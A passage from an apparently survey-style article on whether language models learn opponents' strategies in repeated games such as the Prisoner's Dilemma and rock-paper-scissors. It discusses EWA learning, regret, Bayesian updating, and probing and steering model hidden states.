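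Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, by contrast, resembled permanent retaliation when the opponent was hostile and unconditional cooperation when α rose above about 0.6. They responded to how friendly the opponent was, but in the wrong direction for collecting points, which the prompt told them to do. With the payoffs from the first section, an agent facing a random opponent expects 1 + 4α points per round from defecting and 3α from cooperating, so cooperating earns it 1 + α fewer points. This loss grows as the opponent becomes friendlier. The two models therefore cooperated most when doing so lost them the most points, which can be called reciprocity but isn't strategic learning.

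### Asking for the rule directly

A run shows only the situations that arise in it, so if both players cooperate throughout, it doesn't show what either would have done after a defection. Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by describing each situation to the models instead of having them play the game. Their prompt explained the payoffs (the same as in the first section), labelled the options L and R, and stated what each player had done "in the previous round". They covered all four outcomes of the previous round, as well as the first round, and asked each model 50 times. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model cooperated.

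| Model | Round 1 | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Permanent retaliation |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 | Generous tit-for-tat |

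Generous tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, but has some chance of cooperating after a defection. The researchers chose settings that make the models' answers nearly deterministic, so 50 identical answers are weaker evidence than they seem.

The models in this table could not have been learning about a partner, because one reported round is hardly enough to learn from. Their choices still look like trust, punishment and forgiveness. Pal and colleagues also had the five models play each other for "at least 10 rounds", with the full record in the prompt. Although the models' rules visibly differ, every model cooperated in every round of all 15 games.

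An agent that follows Claude Sonnet 4's rule, Forgiver, loses points by not learning. Against a partner who always defects, it cooperates and gets 0, then defects and gets 1. Forgiver cooperates after mutual defection, so the cycle repeats. The partner gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3 points per round, which is the same as mutual cooperation gives. If there is any chance that the game will stop, defecting is strictly better for the partner because the 5 comes first. This is why Pal and colleagues find that Forgiver stops being an equilibrium as soon as the game can end.

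In a further experiment, the prompt reported two rounds instead of one. If Claude's partner had exploited it in the first and both had defected in the second, Claude now defected again. Against a constant defector, these answers would have it cooperate every third round instead of every second, which lowers the defector's average to 7/3 points per round. The extra round of history helps, but an agent following this longer rule would still cooperate every third round after a thousand defections, whereas an agent that learned from past rounds would stop.

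With two rounds of history, GPT-5 normally defected after being exploited, but it cooperated in 46 of 50 answers if it had exploited the partner in the round before, as though the partner's defection had made them even. This is still a conditional strategy, but it depends on both rounds rather than only the last.

The rules also depended heavily on the prompt. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost constantly, while Llama switched to permanent retaliation. "Be a saint" made every model except Llama cooperate unconditionally. Telling Claude the chance that the game would end after each round had no effect, whether that chance was 1% or 50%. But GPT-5, after exploiting its partner, returned to cooperation in 86% of answers when the chance was 1% and in 18% when it was 50%. This was a reasonable adjustment to the rules of the game, made without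 any information about who GPT-5 was playing.

A fixed rule can also score well. Pal and colleagues calculated what the models' rules would earn against one another under 15 variants of the prompt and payoffs, and Claude's rule came first in 12.

Newer models behave somewhat differently from the GPT-4 of 2023. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models with the full record in the prompt, against each other and against scripts such as tit-for-tat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases up to round 9, but never in round 10, the final round. In Pal and colleagues' games with an announced end, only GPT-5 defected in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defection is good play, but it requires only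 the round number, which the prompt supplies.

Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected. The models could see every earlier round, so each figure is an average over many different histories rather than a probability from a memory-one strategy, which depends only on the last round. Pal and colleagues make this objection to an older study that estimated all four memory-one probabilities from full games, and it seems to apply here too.

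### Fixed and changing partners

If retaliation and forgiveness serve to influence a partner's future moves, they have little point when the partner changes every round. People respond to this. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses data from human players as its benchmark. In those 100-round games, players cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and in 28.5% when partners changed.

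Gao and Raffo tested five small open models with a fixed partner and with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated 100% of the time in both conditions. Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing partners, the largest fall of the five. Phi Mini's rose from 28% to 50%, and Llama 3.1 8B also cooperated more when partners changed.

Little can be concluded from these differences, because there was apparently one run for each model and condition, and no statistical test. The condition with changing partners also left out the history with the opponent and used an opponent without memory, so three things changed at once. The prompt described the model as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies", which makes the setup poorly suited to showing how a model plays by default.

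Qwen's perfect record of cooperation also doesn't show which rule, if any, it followed. It earned 300 points in 100 rounds, at 3 points per round for mutual cooperation, so its partner must have cooperated every time too. With such a partner, tit-for-tat, permanent retaliation and unconditional cooperation all produce the same record.

The human drop doesn't require learning either, since the players could have acted on the knowledge that their partners would change. Some larger models do something similar when told plainly that the interaction won't continue. In a control experiment, Pal and colleagues told their five models that there would be no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in 50 answers, Gemini cooperated in 8, and Llama 3.3 cooperated in all 50.

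### Opponents that follow a rule themselves

A sharper test gives the same agent two opponents whose rules call for different replies. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) did this in rock-paper-scissors with GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7, and DeepSeek V3 and R1. One scripted bot repeated its move after a win, and after a loss it switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. The other repeated its move after a loss, and after a win it switched to the move that loses to the one it had just played. A player who notices either rule can easily exploit it.

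On average, the models finished 4.5 wins ahead of the first bot and 6.4 behind the second. DeepSeek R1 finished 7 wins ahead of the first and 20 behind the second. Only Claude 3.7 finished ahead of both, and it led the second by less than one win. These results are roughly what one would expect from agents with fixed habits that happen to suit one opponent and not the other.

People beat both bots, the second by 6.4 wins. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that people adapt better, and they may be right. But the best reply to the second bot is to repeat after a win and move up to the next stronger option after a loss. People already tend to repeat winning moves and change losing ones, so part of their success could be because the bot happened to suit their habits.

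The best reply to the first bot is another rule based only on the last round: move up after a win and down after a loss. Playing well against either bot takes no more memory than tit-for-tat. An agent only has to learn which bot it is facing. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) looks for that kind of opponent model in a Prisoner's Dilemma against five fixed strategies.

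## Learning an opponent's pattern and playing well against it

Economists who study how people learn in games usually distinguish two ways of using past rounds. A player who learns by reinforcement repeats choices that earned well and drops those that earned badly, using only their own choices and points. (AI researchers also call a way of training models "reinforcement learning", but here the model's weights don't change.) A player who learns by forming beliefs tracks the other player's moves, estimates the next one and picks the best reply to it. Belief learning is closer to strategic learning because only it involves an opponent model.

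Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper. A reinforcement learner knows only that rock did badly. A belief learner knows that the opponent is inclined to play paper, so scissors looks good even though the player has never tried it.

### One formula for both kinds of learning

Camerer and Ho (1997), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two in a single model, known as EWA. Each option j has an attraction Aⱼ, a number that says how much the player currently favours it. After each round, the player updates a measure of experience, N, and then every attraction:

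N(t) = ρ · N(t − 1) + 1

Aⱼ(t) = [φ · N(t − 1) · Aⱼ(t − 1) + wⱼ · πⱼ(t)] / N(t)

Here πⱼ(t) is what option j earned in round t, or would have earned against the opponent's actual move. The weight wⱼ is 1 for the option the player chose and δ for the others. φ and ρ set how quickly old attractions and old experience fade, respectively. The player chooses option j with a probability proportional to e^(λAⱼ), so attractions affect the choice more strongly when λ is larger.

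With δ = 0, only the chosen option's payoff counts, and the player learns by reinforcement. With δ = 1 and φ = ρ, the formula ranks the options as a belief learner would.

For a numerical example, let a win be worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The player starts with N = 1 and all attractions at 0, chooses rock, and meets paper. With δ = 0.5 and φ = ρ = λ = 1, the new N is 2, and the update looks like this:

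| Option | Payoff against paper | Payoff after weighting | New attraction | Chance of choosing it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (chosen) | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 16% |
| Paper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27% |
| Scissors | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 57% |

With everything else unchanged, the chance of scissors would be 38% if δ were 0 and 74% if δ were 1. Camerer and Ho estimated δ at around 0.5 for people, so people seem to give the payoffs they missed about half the weight of the payoffs they got.

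A learner also has to decide when to stop relying on old evidence. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, describe a version of EWA that adjusts φ to how surprising the opponent's latest move is. While the opponent keeps making the same choice, φ stays at 1 and past experience keeps its full weight. If the opponent switches after nine identical choices, φ drops to 0.19 and the player discounts most of what it had learned.

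Basic EWA keeps one attraction per option regardless of what has just happened, so it can miss patterns in the order of an opponent's moves. For example, an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors is perfectly predictable but plays each a third of the time. A player who forgets slowly will end up with three nearly equal attractions and learn nothing useful. To exploit the cycle, a learner needs separate estimates for separate situations, such as "after the opponent played rock".

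### Three hundred rounds against fifteen bots

The best evidence so far that language models can learn an opponent's pattern comes from the rock-paper-scissors experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used the same points as the example above. In November and December 2025, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, each play 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 scripted bots, for a total of 90,000 choices per model. They compared the models with 411 people who had played the same bots in an earlier experiment.

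Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule in 90% of rounds. One cycles upwards, from rock to paper to scissors, and another cycles downwards. A third plays whatever beats the player's last move, and a fourth copies the player's last move. Two more choose according to their own last move and whether it won, and the hardest also considers how it moved the time before. A player who guesses against such a bot wins a third of the rounds and scores about 200 points a game, while one who knows the rule wins about nine rounds in ten and scores about 800.

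Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, mostly because they reached a nearly optimal win rate much sooner. People eventually caught up. The three models also beat the two bots that react to the last result, against which people did little better than chance. Neither people nor models made progress against the hardest of the seven bots. GPT OSS 120B did well against the simplest bots, but its win rate fell as the game went on.

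A fixed rule that looks only at the last round can't explain the three models' success. Suppose the player has just won with paper against rock. The upward-cycling bot will probably play paper next, which scissors beats, while the downward-cycling bot will probably play scissors, which rock beats. The right reply depends on the bot, so an agent can keep winning against both only if it uses earlier rounds to find out which one it is facing.

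A rule that uses two rounds could do better. One that assumes the bot will repeat its latest step, up or down, wins about 81% of rounds against either cycling bot. It doesn't win more because each irregular move spoils two predictions. Against the bot that copies the player, the same rule wins only about a third of rounds, which is no better than guessing. An agent that learns doesn't need one short rule that suits all the simple bots, which would be hard to write.

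The other eight bots adapt by counting patterns in the player's own moves, predicting the next one and always playing the move that beats it. If a player who usually repeats moves has just played rock, such a bot expects rock again and plays paper. A player who anticipates this plays scissors. Economists call players who understand that others are learning "sophisticated". Such players can also teach, by building up a habit that they intend to break. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, found that adding sophisticated players to EWA improved its predictions of human behaviour. The language models showed little sign of this sophistication. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, the three stronger models did only slightly better than random play. People and GPT OSS 120B did worse than random, so the bots were exploiting them.

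The comparison with people favours the models in one respect. A model received the full written record before every move, whereas people saw each result once and had to remember it. Some of the models' head start may therefore come from better memory rather than better inference. On the other hand, people knew that their opponent's strategy was fixed, which the models' prompt did not mention. The prompt also told the models to "consider the opponent's strategy", so the experiment tests whether models can learn a pattern when they are pointed towards it.

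A complete record evidently isn't enough, because GPT OSS 120B had one too. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model could not combine the information once the text grew long.

Older models did much worse at this game. Wang and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues, in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 played no better than chance against similar bots, and GPT-4 showed some basic opponent modelling but did worse than people. Those games lasted only ten rounds, so a player who needed four or five rounds to recognise a cycle had little time left to exploit it. The comparison therefore somewhat exaggerates the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1, but the shorter games can hardly explain the whole gap, given how quickly the newer models found the patterns.

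### Programs that predict the choices

Win rates show that an agent has learned something, but not what it has learned. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for short programs that could predict each player's next move from the moves before it. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. A program scored well if it gave high probability to the moves the player made and its code was simple. For each kind of player, the researchers picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

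All five programs have two parts. A value table stores how well each choice has scored, and an opponent model stores how often the opponent has made each move. The table below gives the size of each part, so 3 × 3 means nine stored numbers.

| Player | Value table | Learns from choices it did not make | Opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 × 3 × 3 | No | 3: how often each move occurs |
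| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | Yes | 3: how often each move occurs |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 × 3 × 3 | Yes | 3 × 3: what follows each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 × 3 × 3 | Yes | 3 × 3: what follows each move |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 × 3 × 3 | Yes | 3 × 3 × 3: what follows each pair of moves |

Counting an opponent's moves doesn't help against a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, because all three come up equally often. A 3 × 3 table of which move follows which reveals the cycle, since paper always follows rock. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models probably win more because they keep a more detailed model of the opponent.

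That may be right, but the larger opponent model can't be strictly necessary. The 3 × 3 × 3 value table records how well each choice scored after each combination of both players' last moves. Six of the seven fixed bots choose their next move from exactly that information, so in principle the value table alone is enough to beat them, and the program for people includes that table. A 3 × 3 opponent model could speed up learning, since nine numbers take fewer rounds to estimate than 27. This would fit the finding that people reached similar win rates later.

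Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses and say they don't claim to have found the mechanism. Their caution is justified, because the programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 predicted one another's choices almost as well as their own. Scores dropped by at most 0.017, on a scale where guessing scores 0.333. The data are therefore barely enough to distinguish an opponent model with nine numbers from one with 27. Much of the play also remains unexplained, as the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 0.491.

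The search may have favoured familiar ideas. The prompt told the program-writing model that it was an expert in behavioural game theory and asked it for models of human behaviour, so it isn't surprising that most of the well-fitting programs contained value learning and opponent modelling, two staples of that field. The program fitted to people's choices learns nothing from the choices they did not make, although Camerer and Ho found that in other games people give such choices about half as much weight as the ones they made. Either people behave differently in this game, or a different program can fit the same choices.

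The language models also can't literally work the way the programs do, because a program carries its tables from round to round, while each model started every round with only the text. A model that detects the bot's cycle in a hundred lines of text and responds to it would make much the same moves as a program that counts. To tell these two methods apart, researchers have to look for beliefs inside the model.

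### Regret over many rounds

Another way to judge a learner is to compare its total payoff with what it could have had. Let aₜ be the agent's action in round t and oₜ the opponent's. The cumulative regret after T rounds is

R(T) = maxₐ Σ u(a, oₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, oₜ),

with both sums running from round 1 to round T. The first term is the payoff of the best *single* action, played in every round against the moves the opponent actually made. A learner has "no regret" if R(T)/T falls to zero or below as T grows, whatever the opponent does. Total regret may keep rising, but it must rise more slowly than the number of rounds.

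This standard is useful but rather weak. Against the upward-cycling bot, any single action earns about 200 points in 300 rounds. A player who guesses at random earns about the same, and so has almost no regret despite having learned nothing. A player who exploits the cycle earns about 800 and has a regret of around −600. Like single-round regret, cumulative regret favours constant defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

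Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured cumulative regret in now outdated models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each round, the model gave a probability for every action and then learned the loss each action would have produced. It never saw the rules that generated the losses, and the prompt didn't mention regret. Like the drivers' regret records, this feedback gave the model information it would otherwise have had to work out.

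The models mostly did well under these conditions. Their regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds when losses were random, when losses followed a trend or a wave, and in most of the repeated games. The games included six well-known types, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. GPT-4 often had less regret than two standard algorithms with a mathematical guarantee. When it explained its choices, it tended to mention averaging over past rounds and randomizing its actions, which are the main components of such algorithms.

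GPT-4o did less well over 500 rounds, when Park and colleagues showed it each action's total cost instead of the record. If regret grows in proportion to T^β, where T is the number of rounds, average regret per round falls when β is below 1. With random costs, GPT-4o's β was about 0.85, compared with about 0.6 for one of the standard algorithms. At these rates, playing ten times as many rounds would reduce GPT-4o's average regret by about 29% and the algorithm's by about 60%.

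The harder tests used losses designed to mislead a learner. In one, the action with the lower loss alternated from round to round. An agent that always picks the action with the lower total loss so far can get this wrong every time, but GPT-4 predicted the alternation. In another, the losses alternated for a while, and then one action's loss stayed high from then on. GPT-4 beat the standard algorithms when it saw every round but did much worse than them when it saw only totals, which is understandable, since totals don't show the order of the losses.

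GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed in two cases. In one, the action with the lower loss still switched every round, but the losses no longer repeated exactly. The higher loss was a random number between 9 and 10, and the lower loss shrank gradually towards zero. GPT-4 had coped with exact repetition, so its failure here suggests that it had been continuing a pattern of numbers and had not worked out which action would have the lower loss.

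The other failure came against an adversary that saw the model's probabilities before setting the losses. It assigned a loss of 10 to whichever action the model was more likely to choose and 0 to the other. A model that puts 80% on one action then loses 8 per round on average. The two actions' losses add up to 10 in every round, so the better action can't have averaged more than 5, and the model's regret grows by at least 3 per round. Keeping the probabilities close to even would avoid this, but neither model did so consistently. In both cases, Park and colleagues could not rule out that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does when an agent doesn't learn.

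They could remove these failures by training small models directly to reduce regret. The same tests would be interesting to run on current models, especially the noisy sequence, because newer models handled most of the bots in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, which were also noisy.

### Does learning lead to equilibrium?

Kang proves that agents who learn about one another settle near a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions, and these conditions matter more than the conclusion. The proof extends a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, which applies to players who update their beliefs correctly and always choose the exact best reply.

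Language models don't reliably choose the best reply to what they believe, so Kang makes the weaker assumption that the agent picks one hypothesis about its opponent at random, weighted by how strongly it believes each one, and plays the best reply to that hypothesis. An agent that is 70% sure it faces tit-for-tat and 30% sure it faces an unconditional cooperator plays the best reply to tit-for-tat 70% of the time. As evidence accumulates, the agent's belief concentrates on one hypothesis and its play stabilises.

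This works only if the agent chooses from a finite list of possible strategies and the evidence eventually singles out one of them. For example, the agent has to defect to tell tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation. An agent that draws hypotheses at random will at some point defect and find out, though against an opponent that never forgives, that defection would end cooperation for good.

The true strategy must be on the list too, which is much less certain. If the opponent is another language model, its strategy may change with the wording of a prompt that the agent never sees. Kang's case that language models update correctly also rests on studies of stationary tasks, where the thing to learn doesn't change, but an opponent that is itself learning changes as the game goes on. The theorem assumes that an agent can act on its beliefs, yet GPT-4 predicted its partner's alternation and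 then ignored it.

Kang's theorem also leaves out rock-paper-scissors, the game with the best evidence of learning. The theorem applies only if one of the players has a fixed action that guarantees a large enough payoff whatever the opponent does. That payoff must be at least as large as the lowest one the opponent can hold the player to when the player replies as well as possible. In rock-paper-scissors with the points above, a fixed action guarantees only −1, because the opponent can beat it, but the opponent cannot hold a player who replies as well as possible below 2/3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, both payoffs are 1, so the theorem covers it.

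The difficulty behind this exclusion is that two agents can both learn quickly and still never reach an equilibrium. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) studied a simplified version of EWA in games with two players and two options each. In matching pennies, one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. If the first player expects heads, he plays heads. The second player's best reply is tails, the first then wants tails as well, and so on. Players who react quickly to each other's latest moves cycle like this indefinitely or even behave chaotically, while players who average over the whole past can settle at the equilibrium.

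Even where the theorem applies, few experimental results could contradict it, because constant defection and cooperation can both be equilibria of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Kang simulated five games, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to competing marketing promotions, and reports that agents settled into stable equilibrium play, but agents that defected in every round without reading the record would also play an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

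### Players who stay at one level

Teo reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that language models don't revise their beliefs during a game at all. The argument uses level-k reasoning, which can be illustrated with a game called the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players don't think about the others, and their picks average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and picks 22.2. Picks at higher levels continue towards zero, the Nash equilibrium. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) explains a related model, *cognitive hierarchy*, in which each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels, not just the one directly below.

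Teo calls a player static if it keeps the same level throughout a game, and argues that Qwen 2.5 models are static, at a level they learned in training to associate with that type of game. All the evidence from repeated play comes from one game, the ten-round social dilemma described in the first section. Each of four players receives 20 tokens per round, and each token put into the common pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. Teo tried 360 combinations of model size and other settings. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size, and the steepest fall in any combination was 0.63 tokens per round.

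In a separate test, Teo told the models what the others were contributing on average and asked for their own contribution. For each extra token in that average, the largest model, with 32 billion weights, added between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens, which is about what many people do. Teo concludes that the models can respond to others but don't update their response over the rounds.

The flat contributions don't establish this, because each group consisted of four copies of one model with the same settings. Suppose every copy contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times what it expects the others to give on average. If all four give 10 tokens in the first round, each then expects the others to give 10 and contributes 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10 again. Contributions would stay at 10 for all ten rounds even if every copy updated its expectations perfectly, because no round would provide new information. Human groups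 usually include some people who give little, and the others cut their contributions when they notice. A more informative test would put one copy of the model among scripted players whose contributions decline, and check whether its contributions also fall.

Level-k reasoning is also a poor fit for this game. A player who contributes gives up 1 token and gets back 0.4 whatever the others do, so a player who wants the most tokens should contribute nothing at any level above 0. Teo uses the response to others' contributions as a proxy for depth of reasoning, but a stronger response indicates more reciprocity, not necessarily more steps of reasoning.

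The beauty contest would be a better test, and there people clearly do change over time. In the repeated contests that Camerer and colleagues analysed, people started around the middle of the range, and by the fifth round half of them chose numbers from 1 to 10. Teo's models played it only once. Their guesses generally fell as the models got larger, up to 14 billion weights, but the largest model chose 44.4 at every setting of randomness, which isn't a step on the ladder from 50. (It is two thirds of two thirds of 100.)

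Teo accepts that larger models may behave differently, since some of the newer models Affonso tested do defect in a final round. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* also reports that models trained to reason at length before answering did far better than other models in the beauty contest.

Finally, an agent can learn while staying at one level. Wang and colleagues classify all of their fitted programs as level 1 because each models an opponent that doesn't model it in return. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro stays at level 1 for all 300 rounds, but it updates its estimate of what the opponent will do after every round.

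## What models extract from the record and how they act on it

The programs that Wang and colleagues fitted to rock-paper-scissors moves are guesses about what happens inside a model. Researchers can look more directly at open models by reading the numbers a model computes between the record and the move. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They found fairly accurate estimates of the opponent in all three models, but the models used these estimates poorly when choosing moves.

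In the central experiment, the opponent picked A or B with fixed probabilities that weren't given in the prompt. The researchers drew each game's payoffs at random between 0 and 10 and gave the model a record of up to 30 rounds. Both players' past moves were also random, so the model hadn't chosen the moves recorded as its own. It had to answer with only the letter of its next move, so it couldn't write out any reasoning.

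### Reading a model with a probe

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer turns each piece of text into a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict some property from these numbers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its shortcomings. A linear probe can only multiply the numbers by weights and add them up. For an opponent with two options, it amounts to this:

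P(opponent plays A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Sobotka and colleagues ran the models on 4,000 games and recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt. They fitted w and b on 65% of the games to bring the output as close as possible to the opponent's true probability, and kept 20% for the final test.

If the probe predicts well on new games, the hidden state contains the information in a form that is easy to read, but the model may not use it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with Gemma-2-9B, which had to label factual statements true or false. They split the hidden state into thousands of features and deleted small groups of them. Deleting features that mattered both to a probe and to the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features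 that mattered mainly to the probe and 1% for random ones. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't recover (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

### Better estimates than the models report

Sobotka and colleagues also gave each model the same record and asked it directly for the opponent's probabilities. The probe was more accurate than the model's answer. The same was true for three of the four other quantities they tested, which included an opponent's hidden card in a poker game.

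The comparison favours the probe, though, because it trained on thousands of games with known answers and the model saw none. If the opponent has played A in four of six rounds, a model that reports the observed share answers 4/6, or 67%, and some of the models did write fractions like this. But the researchers drew the opponents' probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, and given that, the best estimate is (4 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 62.5%. The probe can learn this correction in training, but the prompt gives the model no reason to make it.

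Another worry is that the probe, rather than Llama, does the inference. To check, the researchers trained an equally simple program on the raw moves and payoffs, without any hidden states. It estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did, so the probe's result on that task shows little more than that Llama's hidden state records the moves. But the raw-data program did no better than chance at finding the game's Nash equilibrium or identifying which of two described types the opponent was. The probe did clearly better on both, which is good evidence that Llama had done some of the inference.

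These estimates get worse when the model has to combine steps. When two possible opponents differed only in how often they played A, probes on the larger models identified the right one more than 75% of the time. When each opponent also played differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%.

### First, middle and latest rounds

Sobotka and colleagues trained a separate probe for each past round to recover the opponent's move from Llama's hidden state after 15 rounds. The first and latest moves were the easiest to recover, with nearly perfect accuracy after about 20 passes through the training data. Moves from the middle rounds took the longest.

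They suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and the end and defecting in between. That may work, but the experiment measures how easily a probe can find a move, and a move that is easy to find may have little influence on the model's choice. A direct test would swap an early move with a middle one and see whether the choice changes. The choice should not change against the opponents in this experiment, because their moves are independent draws.

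### Updating by Bayes' rule

A learner also has to revise its estimate by the right amount after each round. Bayes' rule says what that amount is. Suppose the opponent is either type z or type z′. Let bₜ(z) be the belief after round t that it is type z, and let π(aₜ | z) be the probability that type z makes the move aₜ that the opponent just made. Then

log [bₜ(z) / bₜ(z′)] − log [bₜ₋₁(z) / bₜ₋₁(z′)] = log [π(aₜ | z) / π(aₜ | z′)].

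The left side is the change in the log-odds between the two types, and the right side is the strength of the new evidence. If the first type plays A with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4, seeing A doubles the odds in favour of the first type. A learner that starts at even odds moves to 2 to 1, or a 67% probability of the first type. A second A moves the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Seeing B divides the odds by three, because the probabilities of B are 0.2 and 0.6.

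*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which measures how well a model follows Bayes' rule. It is the correlation, over many cases, between the model's actual changes in log-odds and the changes the rule predicts. A model that always moves half as far as it should still scores a perfect 1, so one also needs the slope of the relationship, which would be 0.5 for that model. Imran and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion weights on short texts outside games. Larger models generally had higher coherence, but every model moved too little, with slopes of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the smallest and largest models in each family.

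In the repeated games, Llama's decoded beliefs started with a slope of about 1. By round 10, the coherence of the decoded beliefs had fallen to less than half its initial value for all three models, and the slopes had fallen too. Llama's later updates were mostly in the right direction but too small. The models' stated beliefs also lost coherence over the rounds, though they were less coherent to begin with.

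This decline probably does little harm against a fixed opponent. With the two types above, ten typical rounds against the first type contain eight As and two Bs, so the odds in favour of that type are 2⁸/3², or about 28 to 1. A learner that is already 97% sure loses little by reacting too weakly to round 11. The decline would matter more if the opponent changed its behaviour. One possible cause is that the hidden state tracks the *share* of As instead of the count. Later rounds then change the share less, although Bayes' rule gives every round the same weight.

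Language models can update too much as well as too little. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion weights on predicting the next flip of a biased coin over 100 flips. The smaller models' predictions stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The study also asked models to infer a film viewer's tastes from a series of ratings and predict how that viewer would rate another film. Larger models inferred the tastes better, but their predictions did not reliably improve.

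### From the estimate to the move

An estimate of the opponent is only worth something if it leads to a better move. Suppose A earns the model 2 points when the opponent plays A and 8 when the opponent plays B, while B earns 6 and 5. If p is the probability that the opponent plays A, the model should compare

2p + 8(1 − p) with 6p + 5(1 − p).

A is better when p is below 3/7 (about 43%), and B is better when p is above it. The estimate of p therefore only has to fall on the correct side of that threshold.

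Sobotka and colleagues calculated what the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned, and it beat the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure counts any gain, however small, and a model that puts some probability on each letter always earns slightly less than a firm best reply would. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random choice and the best possible play, and replying to the decoded belief would have recovered 96.2% of the remaining distance.

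These results don't show that the models mainly fail to use what they know about the opponent. When all payoffs are independent random numbers, one option is better against both of the opponent's moves in half of the games. In the paper's example prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the model believes about the opponent. A model that answers A has failed to compare the payoffs. Separate results for games in which the belief matters would be useful.

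Part of the failure comes from Llama's preference for the letter A, which is unrelated to the opponent or the payoffs. When the best reply to the decoded belief was A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best reply was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. Llama still favoured A after the researchers swapped the labels so that B came first, so the preference is for the letter and not its place in the list. The made-up past moves may also have made Llama play worse, since random moves in the record would mislead a model that tends to imitate its own earlier choices.

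Does the decoded belief affect the move at all? To find out, the researchers changed it directly, a technique called steering. They added a multiple of the probe's weights w to the hidden state, which pushes the decoded belief towards a different opponent without touching the prompt. Then they compared the model's move with the one it made when the opponent really did behave that way. In the repeated games, steering brought the model's letter probabilities closer to this target in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was no better than chance. So the belief has some influence in the repeated games, but apparently not much. (Or the model relies mostly on other parts of the hidden state that also reflect the opponent, and steering leaves those alone.)

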